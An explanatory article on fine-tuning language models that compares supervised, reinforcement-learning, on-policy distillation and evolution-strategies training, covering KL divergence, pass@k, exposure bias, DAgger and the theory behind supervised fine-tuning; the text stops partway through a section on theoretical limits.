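# Fine-tuning language models on their own samples: evolution strategies, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation compared with supervised and off-policy training

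## Fine-tuning a language model: sources of text, training signals and basic terms

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Developers use it to turn a general predictor of text into a system that answers questions, follows instructions or solves problems in one domain. The model may learn from responses written by people, by a stronger model, or by itself during training. The source matters because a model in use continues its own text, including its mistakes, while a model trained only on text written by others may get no practice at continuing from such mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Reinforcement learning, on-policy distillation and evolution strategies all train on text produced by the model or a close copy of it. Each also has drawbacks that supervised training on good reference text avoids.

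### How a language model produces text

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given a prompt and the response so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it picks a token that marks the end. The program can pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens.

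Since each token depends on the ones before it, the probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the often billions of numbers that training adjusts. A two-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 has probability $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The symbol $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where a rule for choosing actions is called a policy. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the language model as the policy, the prompt and the response so far as the state, and the next token as the action. Each chosen token becomes part of the next state, so an error at the third token changes the state for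 every later token. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the model during training.

Pretraining sets a model's weights by training it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably respond in the form of an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

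Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights, and so the probability of each possible response, but not its architecture or the way it generates text token by token. How much fine-tuning can add is disputed. On one view, which Lambert calls the elicitation theory, it mostly draws out abilities that the base model already has. This was plausible when fine-tuning used much less computing than pretraining. DeepSeek R1, an influential reasoning model of early 2025, took 147,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning after 2.8 million GPU hours of pretraining. Lambert now expects the theory to hold mainly for light fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing used to train the strongest models.

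### Who wrote the text, and what signal comes with it

Two questions are enough to distinguish the main methods. The first is who wrote the responses in the training data. Zhao and colleagues put this question ahead of the mathematical form of the training objective, because it determines which states the model trains on and which of its failures training can expose. Text the model wrote contains its own errors, while text from other sources can contain solutions it would rarely produce.

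Training is on-policy when the responses come from the current version of the model, and off-policy when they come from people, another model or an older version of the same model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, apply the distinction strictly. A response that was on-policy when the model produced it becomes off-policy as the weights change, even if it is given a new score. Other work uses the term more loosely, so two papers that both report on-policy data may mean different things. Lambert notes that work on preference training often calls any text from the same edition of a model "on-policy", including text from before the preference training began.

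Fine-tuning methods also differ in the training signal that accompanies the text. The signal can be a target token at each position, as when the model is trained to reproduce a reference solution word for word. A teacher model's probabilities can also serve as the signal, and these rank the alternative tokens at each position as well. Other methods use a preference, which is a judgement that one response is better than another, or a reward, which is a single number for a whole response. Rewards may come from a reward model trained on human preferences or from a verifier, a program that checks the response and usually returns 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.

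These signals carry very different amounts of information. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 blog post by the company Thinking Machines, compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach. The result depends on the player's own moves, but it comes only once per game and does not identify the bad move. Watching a grandmaster shows a novice a strong move at every turn, but in positions the novice rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is like having a teacher grade each of the novice's own moves.

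| Method | Source of the text | Signal | Amount of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | People or another model | Reference tokens | One target per token |
| Preference training | Usually stored responses, sometimes fresh ones from the current model | Which response is better | One judgement per pair |
| Reinforcement learning | Current model | Reward from a verifier or reward model | Usually one number per response |
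| On-policy distillation | Current model | Teacher's probabilities | One comparison per token |
| Evolution strategies (ES) | Copies of the current model with random noise in the weights | Reward | One score per copy |

Thinking Machines call the signal in supervised fine-tuning (the first row) dense, whereas Cui, Li and Li (2026) list it as sparse in *A Brief Overview*. Their own loss formula has a term for every token, so "dense" is the better description. However, the reference text provides no information about the tokens it does not contain.

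Distillation trains a student model on the output of a teacher model, and it can be on-policy or off-policy. If the teacher generates complete responses and the student learns to reproduce them, the procedure is off-policy and is the same as supervised fine-tuning on model-written text.

Evolution strategies fit the scheme less neatly. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of them to language models. In this version, each noisy copy of the model responds by greedy decoding, so the copies' responses differ only because of the noise in their weights. The update uses each copy's score and noise but no token probabilities, so the text affects it only through the reward function's score. The text is new in every round and comes from close neighbours of the current model, but not from the current model itself.

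### Loss, expected reward and KL divergence

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the negative log-likelihood of the reference responses in a dataset $D$:

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over the dataset. A reference token that the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the tokens with the lowest probabilities have the strongest effect on training. The formula conditions each prediction on $y_{<t}$, the reference text before token $t$, and never on text the model has generated.

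Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward. For a model that receives one reward $r(x,y)$ at the end of each response, the objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

With a verifier that returns 1 or 0, this is the average chance of a correct response. The prompts come from the dataset, but the model generates the responses, so changing its weights also changes which responses enter the average. A response that the model never samples contributes nothing to the estimate, however good it is.

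The third quantity, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order of the distributions matters because the average is over samples from the first, $P$. Let $q$ be the target, such as a teacher, and $\pi$ the model. Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \parallel \pi)$, averages over samples from the target, while reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel q)$, averages over samples from the model.

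Supervised fine-tuning is closely related to minimising forward KL. Song and Zheng write the loss against a teacher's probabilities as the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy (the randomness of its own choices). The entropy does not depend on the student, so lowering the loss lowers the forward KL by the same amount. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) points out that maximising the likelihood of text sampled from the teacher has the same effect. Calculating reverse KL also requires the target's probabilities for the tokens that the student samples. Thinking Machines subtract the teacher's log-probability from the student's at each of these tokens. A finished document contains no such probabilities, so a collection of human solutions can supply samples for forward KL but cannot directly supply the scores for reverse KL.

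### Why the direction of the divergence matters

Suppose a question has three possible answers. The target gives a probability of 0.495 to each of the two good answers, A and B, and 0.01 to the bad answer, C. Suppose also that the model is too limited to match the target, and can only spread its probability evenly over all three answers or concentrate it on A.

| Distribution | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
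|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Concentrated model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread model. Nearly half of the target's samples are B, and the concentrated model gives B a probability of only 0.01, which adds 1.93 to its forward KL. Reverse KL is lower for the concentrated model. A third of the spread model's samples are C, which the target almost rules out, and this adds 1.17 to the spread model's reverse KL. The concentrated model rarely produces B, so neglecting B barely affects its reverse KL. Researchers call the first tendency mode-covering and the second mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. In this case the mode-covering model gives both good answers but also gives the bad one a third of the time, while the mode-seeking model is nearly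 always right but rarely gives one of the good answers.

The example depends on the model being unable to match the target. A model that could represent any distribution could match the target exactly, and both divergences would be zero. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, argue that the two tendencies do not appear in language-model distillation at all, since both directions lead to the same solution given enough training. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that this equivalence assumes a student with enough capacity and exact optimization, and that real distillation rarely has either. This objection is persuasive when the student is much smaller than the teacher, but less so when they are similar in size.

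Many versions of reinforcement learning add a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that the penalty, its strength and the reward together define the target distribution. That target may already concentrate on a few answers, in which case the direction of the KL term does not determine how varied the trained model will be.

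### Pass@k and the recurring test tasks

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. It can distinguish a model that solves half of the problems every time from one that solves every problem half of the time. Both have an accuracy, or pass@1, of 50 per cent, but at $k = 10$ the first stays at 50 per cent and the second reaches 99.9 per cent.

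Drawing exactly $k$ responses and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random subset of size $k$ contains at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

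If a problem has 10 responses, 2 of them correct, and $k = 5$, there are 252 ways to choose 5 responses, and 56 of them contain only wrong ones, so the estimate is $1 - 56/252$, or about 0.78. The simpler formula $1 - (1 - 0.2)^5$ gives 0.67, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. They used 200 samples per problem for values of $k$ up to 100. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the estimator requires samples drawn independently from the model and an $n$ that is reasonably large relative to $k$.

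Pass@k depends on the sampling temperature, since more varied samples help at large $k$ and can hurt at $k = 1$. Chen and colleagues therefore tune the temperature separately for each $k$. Guessing also inflates pass@k. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses include the correct answer 94 per cent of the time, so pass@k is most informative on problems where a correct answer is hard to guess.

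Six test tasks recur in comparisons of fine-tuning methods:

- Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target from given numbers. Qiu and colleagues give the example of making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, with the solution 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems that take several steps.
- MATH contains harder problems from mathematics competitions.
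- MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge across 57 subjects, from law to physics.
- HellaSwag tests everyday common sense through the choice of the most plausible continuation of a short passage.
- IFEval tests instruction following with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

Countdown, GSM8K and MATH suit training with a verifier, because a program can check the final answer. Researchers often use MMLU, HellaSwag and IFEval to measure forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning. For example, Thinking Machines trained a model on internal company documents and used IFEval to check whether it still followed instructions afterwards.

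## Exposure bias: the case against training only on reference text

Exposure bias arises from teacher forcing, which trains a model to predict each token from the reference tokens before it. The model learns to predict token 150 of a response from 149 reference tokens, but in use it must predict that token from 149 tokens it generated itself.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, write the mismatch as two sums. Let $q$ be the source of the reference text and $\pi$ the model. Let $\ell(s)$ be the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities after a prefix $s$, meaning the text so far. The loss in training and the loss in use are then

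$$L_{\text{train}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_q^t}\left[\ell(s)\right], \qquad L_{\text{use}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\left[\ell(s)\right]$$

$d_q^t$ is the distribution of prefixes that the source produces before token $t$, and $d_\pi^t$ is the distribution that the model produces. The first sum is the usual supervised loss up to a constant, and the second differs from it only in where the prefixes come from. If the first sum were exactly zero, the model would produce the same distribution of prefixes as the source, and the second sum would also be zero. Exposure bias therefore affects only imperfect models, and its severity depends on how much a small training loss grows when the prefixes come from the model.

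### How error can grow with the square of the length

The standard argument against training only on reference text comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from an expert's recorded actions. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that a learner's total error can grow with the square of the number of steps.

Suppose that a task takes $T$ steps, that a bad step costs at most 1, and that the expert has one right action in each state. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance that the learner picks a different action at step $t$ in a state that the expert would reach, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of these chances. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in states like those in its training data. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$.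 After that, the learner may be in a state unlike anything in the data. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, which makes $T-t+1$ bad steps including the first. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can spoil.

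Suppose a language model has an error rate of $\epsilon = 0.0001$ per token and writes a response of $T = 1{,}000$ tokens. If errors stay isolated, the average number of wrong tokens is $1{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 0.1$. If the model never recovers from an error, token $t$ is wrong with probability $1-(1-\epsilon)^t$, the chance that an error has occurred at or before it. Summed over the response, this gives an average of 48.4 wrong tokens. The bound $T^2\epsilon$ is 100, about twice as high, because it is calculated as if every mistake came at the first token.

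| Response length | Errors stay isolated | Each error spoils ten tokens | The model never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.1 wrong | about 1 wrong | 48 wrong |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.2 wrong | about 2 wrong | 187 wrong |
| 10,000 tokens | 1 wrong | about 10 wrong | 3,679 wrong |

Doubling the length from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens nearly quadruples the last column but only doubles the others. That last column's growth slows at 10,000 tokens because most responses that long contain an error, and the number of wrong tokens can't exceed the response's length. Responses also vary widely around these averages. At 1,000 tokens, about 90 per cent of the responses from the model that never recovers are perfect, and the rest average about 500 wrong tokens.

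Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which errors do grow this fast. Its formula fits a model that has to alternate 0s and 1s. One slip makes every later digit wrong until a second slip corrects the sequence. With the figures above, the formula gives 47 wrong digits. These errors don't come from a lack of training, because the model still alternates correctly after the slip, starting from the wrong digit.

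An early error can lead the model into text that it handles badly, or it can spoil the rest of the response however well the model continues. Strictly speaking, exposure bias is only the first problem, and training on the model's own text can reduce it. The quadratic bound covers both problems, but it is a worst case, and later theory shows that supervised training can avoid quadratic growth under certain conditions.

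### DAgger: expert labels for the learner's own states

Expert demonstrations seldom show how to recover from a mistake, because experts seldom make the mistakes that a learner makes. Ross and colleagues addressed this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner performs the task itself, mistakes included.
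3. For every state that the learner reached, the expert supplies the action that the expert would have taken there.
4. The program adds these labels to the dataset and trains a new learner on everything collected so far.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the program keeps the learner that performs best in validation.

The analysis needs two quantities. Let $\epsilon$ now be the rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert in the learner's own states. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine that the learner controls the first $t$ steps and the expert controls the rest. Giving the learner one more step raises the expected cost by at most $u$ times the chance that the two disagree at that step. It takes $T$ such changes to go from full control by the expert to full control by the learner, so

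$$J(\text{learner}) \;\le\; J(\text{expert}) + uT\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost. For a fixed $u$, the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length. Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly $uT$ rounds, at least one of DAgger's learners meets a bound of this form, apart from a constant. Here $\epsilon$ is the lowest error that any single learner of the chosen type could achieve on all the states visited. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss (one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), which a neural network does not have. For language models it is therefore a reason to expect improvement and not a guarantee.

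How much DAgger can help depends on $u$. In the middle column of the table, where an error spoils ten tokens, $u$ is about 10. If even the expert cannot undo a mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic in $T$ again. The error rate may also be higher than before, because the learner has to match the expert in a wider range of states, which a small model may not be able to do.

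Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person drove laps of a floating racetrack. Controllers trained only on those laps kept falling off, and adding more laps did not help because they were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the controller no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The supervised controller often got stuck against obstacles because its data contained no examples of getting free. DAgger's later rounds supplied such examples. These simple linear controllers were far less able to generalise than a language model, but the gap in their training data is easy to see.

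Applying DAgger to a language model requires an expert that can judge what should follow any text the model writes. People could not do this for millions of tokens, but a teacher model can, and on-policy distillation uses one as the expert.

### Scheduled sampling and sequence-level training

In 2015 Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which needs no expert. At each position during training, a random draw determines whether the model's next input is the reference token or a token the model chose. Training starts with only reference tokens and gradually brings in more of the model's own. The target is always the reference token for that position.

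Scheduled sampling causes trouble because it keeps the reference's next word as the target even after the model's own words have changed the prefix. In DAgger, the expert would supply a new target for the changed prefix. Suppose the reference is "The cat sat down" and the model has written "The small". The next target is still "sat", so training teaches the model to write "The small sat".

More data does not remove the problem. Suppose half of all reference texts are AA and half are BB. The model learns to begin with A or B equally often. If its second input during training is always its own first token, that token is independent of the reference text that supplies the target. After its own A, the target is equally likely to be A or B, so the model scores best by predicting each with probability 0.5. The trained model then writes AB or BA in half of its responses, though neither occurs in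 the data. If the input is the model's own token only half the time, and the reference token otherwise, the best prediction after A is A with probability 0.75, and a quarter of the responses are still AB or BA.

Statisticians call an objective inconsistent if unlimited data still leads to the wrong answer. Teacher forcing is consistent because it minimises forward KL, which is lowest when the model matches the data distribution, as He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. Scheduled sampling is inconsistent, but it trains the model on imperfect prefixes. It may still help a small model with limited data, and keeping the share of the model's own tokens low limits the harm.

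Ranzato and colleagues, whose 2016 paper defined exposure bias, dropped the token-by-token target. In their method, sequence-level training, the model writes a whole sequence, a program scores it against the reference, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring sequences more likely. The model first trains on reference text, because an untrained model would almost never write a high-scoring sequence. The method never trains the model to follow a prefix with a reference token that does not fit it. The drawback is that the training signal is sparse, with only one score per sequence.

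Many other remedies followed, including generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator to produce text that a second network cannot distinguish from real text. But teacher forcing remained the dominant method. He and colleagues noted that several comparisons had found text GANs no better than teacher forcing, and sometimes worse. Arora and colleagues objected that when a remedy did improve results, its inventors had not shown that reduced exposure bias was the reason.

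### Measurements on early language models

He et al. tested the claim with a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue prefixes that were either real text or text it had written itself. If exposure bias were serious, the model should continue real prefixes much better, and the advantage should grow with the length of the prefix.

On automatic measures of quality and diversity, the model's continuations of real prefixes were better than its continuations of its own prefixes by about 1 per cent or less. A second experiment used a large model as the data source, so the correct next-token probabilities were known exactly. A smaller model's predictions were usually 1 to 2 per cent further from these probabilities after its own prefixes than after the large model's. On a scale of 0 to 5, human raters gave continuations of 40-token prefixes 3.37 for quality when the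 prefix was real and 3.33 when the model had written it. The difference in consistency with the prefix was about 3 per cent. None of these gaps clearly widened as the prefixes lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens.

He and colleagues also shuffled the words of real prefixes. This made the model's continuation noticeably worse at first, but the effect faded as the model wrote further. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it stops errors from building up. They acknowledge that their measure is only a proxy, since a model that ignored its prefix would show no exposure bias and still write nonsense. One of the GANs they tested did better after its own prefixes than after real ones, although its text was worse overall.

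Arora and colleagues, however, found that error grew faster than in proportion to the length of the generated text, close to the quadratic pattern. They gave a small GPT-2 model (117 million parameters) 20,000 Wikipedia prompts of 50 tokens and let it continue each one to a total of 512. At each length they compared the accumulated error with a baseline that assumed the error per token stayed at the level measured on real prefixes. The model made 39 per cent more error than the baseline with ordinary sampling and 25 per cent more at a temperature of 1.2. With greedy decoding it made 61 per cent more, and its text became repetitive.

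The error grew quadratically, but the excess was modest. An excess of 61 per cent multiplies the total error by 1.6, whereas the worst case would multiply it by the number of tokens. The standard of comparison is also questionable. It was another GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which had also learned only from reference text, so its probabilities after garbled or repetitive passages are a poor guide to what ought to come next. The result for ordinary sampling is cleaner than the greedy one, because greedy decoding produces unnatural text even from a perfect model.

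The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Arora and colleagues found that the excess grew roughly linearly with length. At that rate, 39 per cent at 512 tokens corresponds to about 5 per cent at 60 tokens, not far above what He and colleagues measured with different methods. But He and colleagues saw no rise, though one of a few points should have been faintly visible in their data. For short passages of encyclopedic prose, exposure bias was real but small. Errors also do less damage in such prose than in a calculation, because a slightly odd sentence seldom makes the next one impossible to write, while a wrong number affects everything that depends on it.

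Arora and colleagues also found that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts held-out text, correlated almost perfectly with the error per token (0.9997) but only loosely with the accumulated error (0.40). A good perplexity score is only weak evidence that a model can keep errors from accumulating over a long response.

### Measurements on current models

Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, argue that because teacher forcing resets the prefix after every error, "the model never learns to recover from failure". Taken literally, this is too strong, because He and colleagues observed self-recovery in a model trained only with teacher forcing. The claim is more plausible for tasks in which recovery means noticing and correcting a specific mistake.

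Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a task that isolates the effect. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But without reasoning before each answer, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of the runs.

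Even at a constant 99 per cent accuracy per turn, half of all runs would contain a mistake by turn 69. But accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the fall did not come from counting old errors again.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is an effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors increased. In models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, the effect of length almost disappeared over 100 turns, but the effect of errors remained.

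This is good evidence that errors lead to more errors in large models, but weaker evidence that the cause is a lack of training on their own outputs. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models continue the pattern in their context, much as they pick up a task from examples in a prompt. A document with many errors is likely to contain more, so even a perfect predictor of text would produce more errors after earlier ones. If so, the problem comes from training models to predict likely text, and it would remain even if the training data covered every possible prefix. Training that rewards correct answers could help under either explanation.

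Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to work step by step did not have this effect, and asking them to check their answers helped only partly. Reinforcement learning may have taught the reasoning models to produce a correct answer instead of a likely continuation, or they may have been less influenced by the history. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and the chat format removed the reasoning of previous turns. Deleting earlier turns also helped models that do not reason, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from a cleaner context. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

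It also placed the errors in earlier answers, not in the reasoning for the current one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, looked at errors within a single long response. They compressed Qwen3 models to fewer than three bits per weight, which disturbs every next-token prediction slightly. They then trained the compressed models to match the original's probabilities on a fixed collection of text. The training restored short answers far better than long ones:

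| Test | Typical length of the original model's response | Share of the original's score that the compressed models kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | No generated text | 86% |
| GSM8K | About 130 tokens | 56% |
| MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) | About 410 tokens | 27% |
| AMC23 (a mathematics competition) | About 3,200 tokens | 16% |

The failures also looked like accumulated error. On MATH-500, 70 per cent of the responses from one compressed model ended in a repeating loop, compared with 12 per cent for the original model. But the longer tests are harder, so difficulty could explain part of the decline in the table.

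In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers started from the same points and continued training the models either on the teacher's text or on text the models wrote themselves. The prompts, the teacher and the number of training steps were the same. Training on the models' own text gave better results in all 16 comparisons. In one case, it raised MATH-500 accuracy from 20.6 to 45.6 per cent, while further training on the teacher's text raised it only to 23.2 per cent. Doubling or tripling the first phase of training on the teacher's text added almost nothing. But the models that trained on their own text also received rewards for correct answers and were trained with reverse instead of forward KL, so Chen and colleagues cannot attribute a particular share of the gain to exposure bias.

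### Telling exposure bias from other causes

Researchers often diagnose exposure bias when a model does worse on longer tasks. In *GRAFT*, for example, Gao, Ren and colleagues (2026) partly blame it for failures in planning which software tools to use in sequence, where one early mistake leads to others. Their remedy includes training on the model's own plans, but it also adds a teacher that can see the correct plan and a breakdown of the task, so better results could come from that extra information.

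Other faults in supervised data can cause similar symptoms. Shen and colleagues list two: large amounts of uninformative text, and common, easy tokens that influence training more than the few tokens on which the reasoning depends. Either could raise a model's error rate at every step, and long responses would then fail more often even if no error caused another.

Two substitutions help separate the possibilities. The first replaces the model's own prefix with a correct one, as He and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues did. The second keeps the flawed prefix but has a stronger model continue it.

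| Main cause of the failure | The same model continues a correct prefix | A stronger model continues the flawed prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge or skill | Still fails | Succeeds |
| Difficulty with long text | Still fails | Succeeds if it handles long text better |
| Exposure bias | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A mistake that is hard to undo | Succeeds | Fails |

With the first substitution, a model given half of a correct solution to a mathematics problem may do better merely because less work remains. The running-total task avoids this because each turn is equally hard, whatever came before.

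*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a version of the second substitution, in which a model with 4 billion parameters continued solutions begun by a model with 0.6 billion. As the smaller model's part grew longer, the larger model's accuracy fell rapidly towards that of the smaller one. Some of this is unavoidable, because a nearly finished solution already contains its answer, but the speed of the fall suggests that many early mistakes are hard to undo, so that $u$ in DAgger's bound is large. The stronger model may also have trouble with prefixes unlike its own, which would make it an imperfect stand-in for an expert. Where mistakes are hard to undo, practice at recovery has limited value, and training has to prevent the early mistakes.

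The most convincing evidence would come from a training experiment that changes only the source of the prefixes. Two copies of a model would train with the same prompts, teacher, loss function and number of tokens, but one would train on reference prefixes and the other on prefixes it had generated. If the second copy did better after flawed prefixes but not after correct ones, exposure bias would be the likely cause. A third copy could train on flawed prefixes written by another model, followed by good corrections. If it did as well as the second copy, the problem would be that the reference data lacked mistakes and corrections, and supervised training could fix it.

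## The case for supervised fine-tuning with better data

Defenders of supervised fine-tuning accept that models trained on reference text often fail on unfamiliar tasks. They attribute this more to having too few examples, too little variety, poor solutions, or training that stopped too early than to the method itself. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give them good support, but the best supervised data in those experiments usually came from a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

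### What supervised training offers

A reference response gives the model a target at every token, even if the model would almost never have written that response itself. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model samples. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and writes eight responses each time the problem comes up. It will produce a correct response about once every 1,250 times it sees the problem, and until then it learns nothing from the verifier. A single reference solution would give it hundreds of targets the first time the problem came up.

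Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. Their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models earned little or no reward on two puzzle games, so the models needed ten steps of supervised training before reinforcement learning could begin.

Supervised training also takes less computing time per response. A model has to generate text one token at a time, but it can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel, and developers can reuse the same responses for many models. Supervised training tends to be more stable too. In one of Lin and colleagues' games, Llama 3.1 8B solved 43 per cent of puzzles of the kind it had trained on after reinforcement learning, and 99 per cent after supervised training on worked solutions.

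### When supervised training escapes the quadratic bound

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that one of the quadratic bound's two factors of length, the number of chances to make a mistake, disappears under certain assumptions. Behaviour cloning is the name for supervised training in imitation learning. The assumptions are:

- Some setting of the model's weights behaves exactly like the expert.
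- The set of possible models does not become more complex as responses get longer. This is plausible when the same weights handle every position, as in a language model.
- Training minimises the log loss (the usual supervised loss) on responses sampled from the expert.

Let $n$ be the number of expert responses, $|\Pi|$ the number of models that training can choose from, and $R$ the largest total reward that a response can earn. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same state, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

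$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{learner}) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is now the expected total reward. The length $T$ affects the bound only through $R$. With a million possible models, 14,000 expert responses and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is $0.01R$. If each response earns a single reward of 0 or 1, the learner is at most one percentage point less accurate than the expert, whether responses have 100 tokens or 10,000. If every token can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = T$ and the loss grows in proportion to length. A real network has vastly more than a million settings, so the example illustrates the form of the bound and not its realistic size.

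The proof works with whole responses instead of single tokens. As in the argument for the quadratic bound, the learner stays in the expert's states until it first departs from the expert, so the chance of at least one departure is the same in the expert's states as in the learner's own. Minimising the summed log loss maximises the likelihood of whole responses, and standard statistical results then bound the chance of any departure by a multiple of $\log|\Pi|/n$. The older argument bounded this chance by multiplying a per-token error rate by $T$.

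Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the set of models, no method, not even DAgger, can do better in every case.

An expert that produces text is seldom deterministic, because many continuations are acceptable. When the expert chooses at random, the gap may shrink only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many responses instead of twice as many. The bound still does not depend on length if each response gets a single reward, but if there is a reward at every token, the number of responses needed can grow with the square of the length. Consulting the expert does not avoid this growth in the worst case.

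### Where the theory may not fit language models

The most doubtful assumption is that one of the available models matches the source exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when none does in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They compared distributions of whole responses by squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that do not overlap. In some cases the best available model is within $\varepsilon^2$ of the source, but supervised training selects a model at a distance of about $\varepsilon^2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in a response. If $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0001 and responses have 1,000 tokens, that distance is roughly 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

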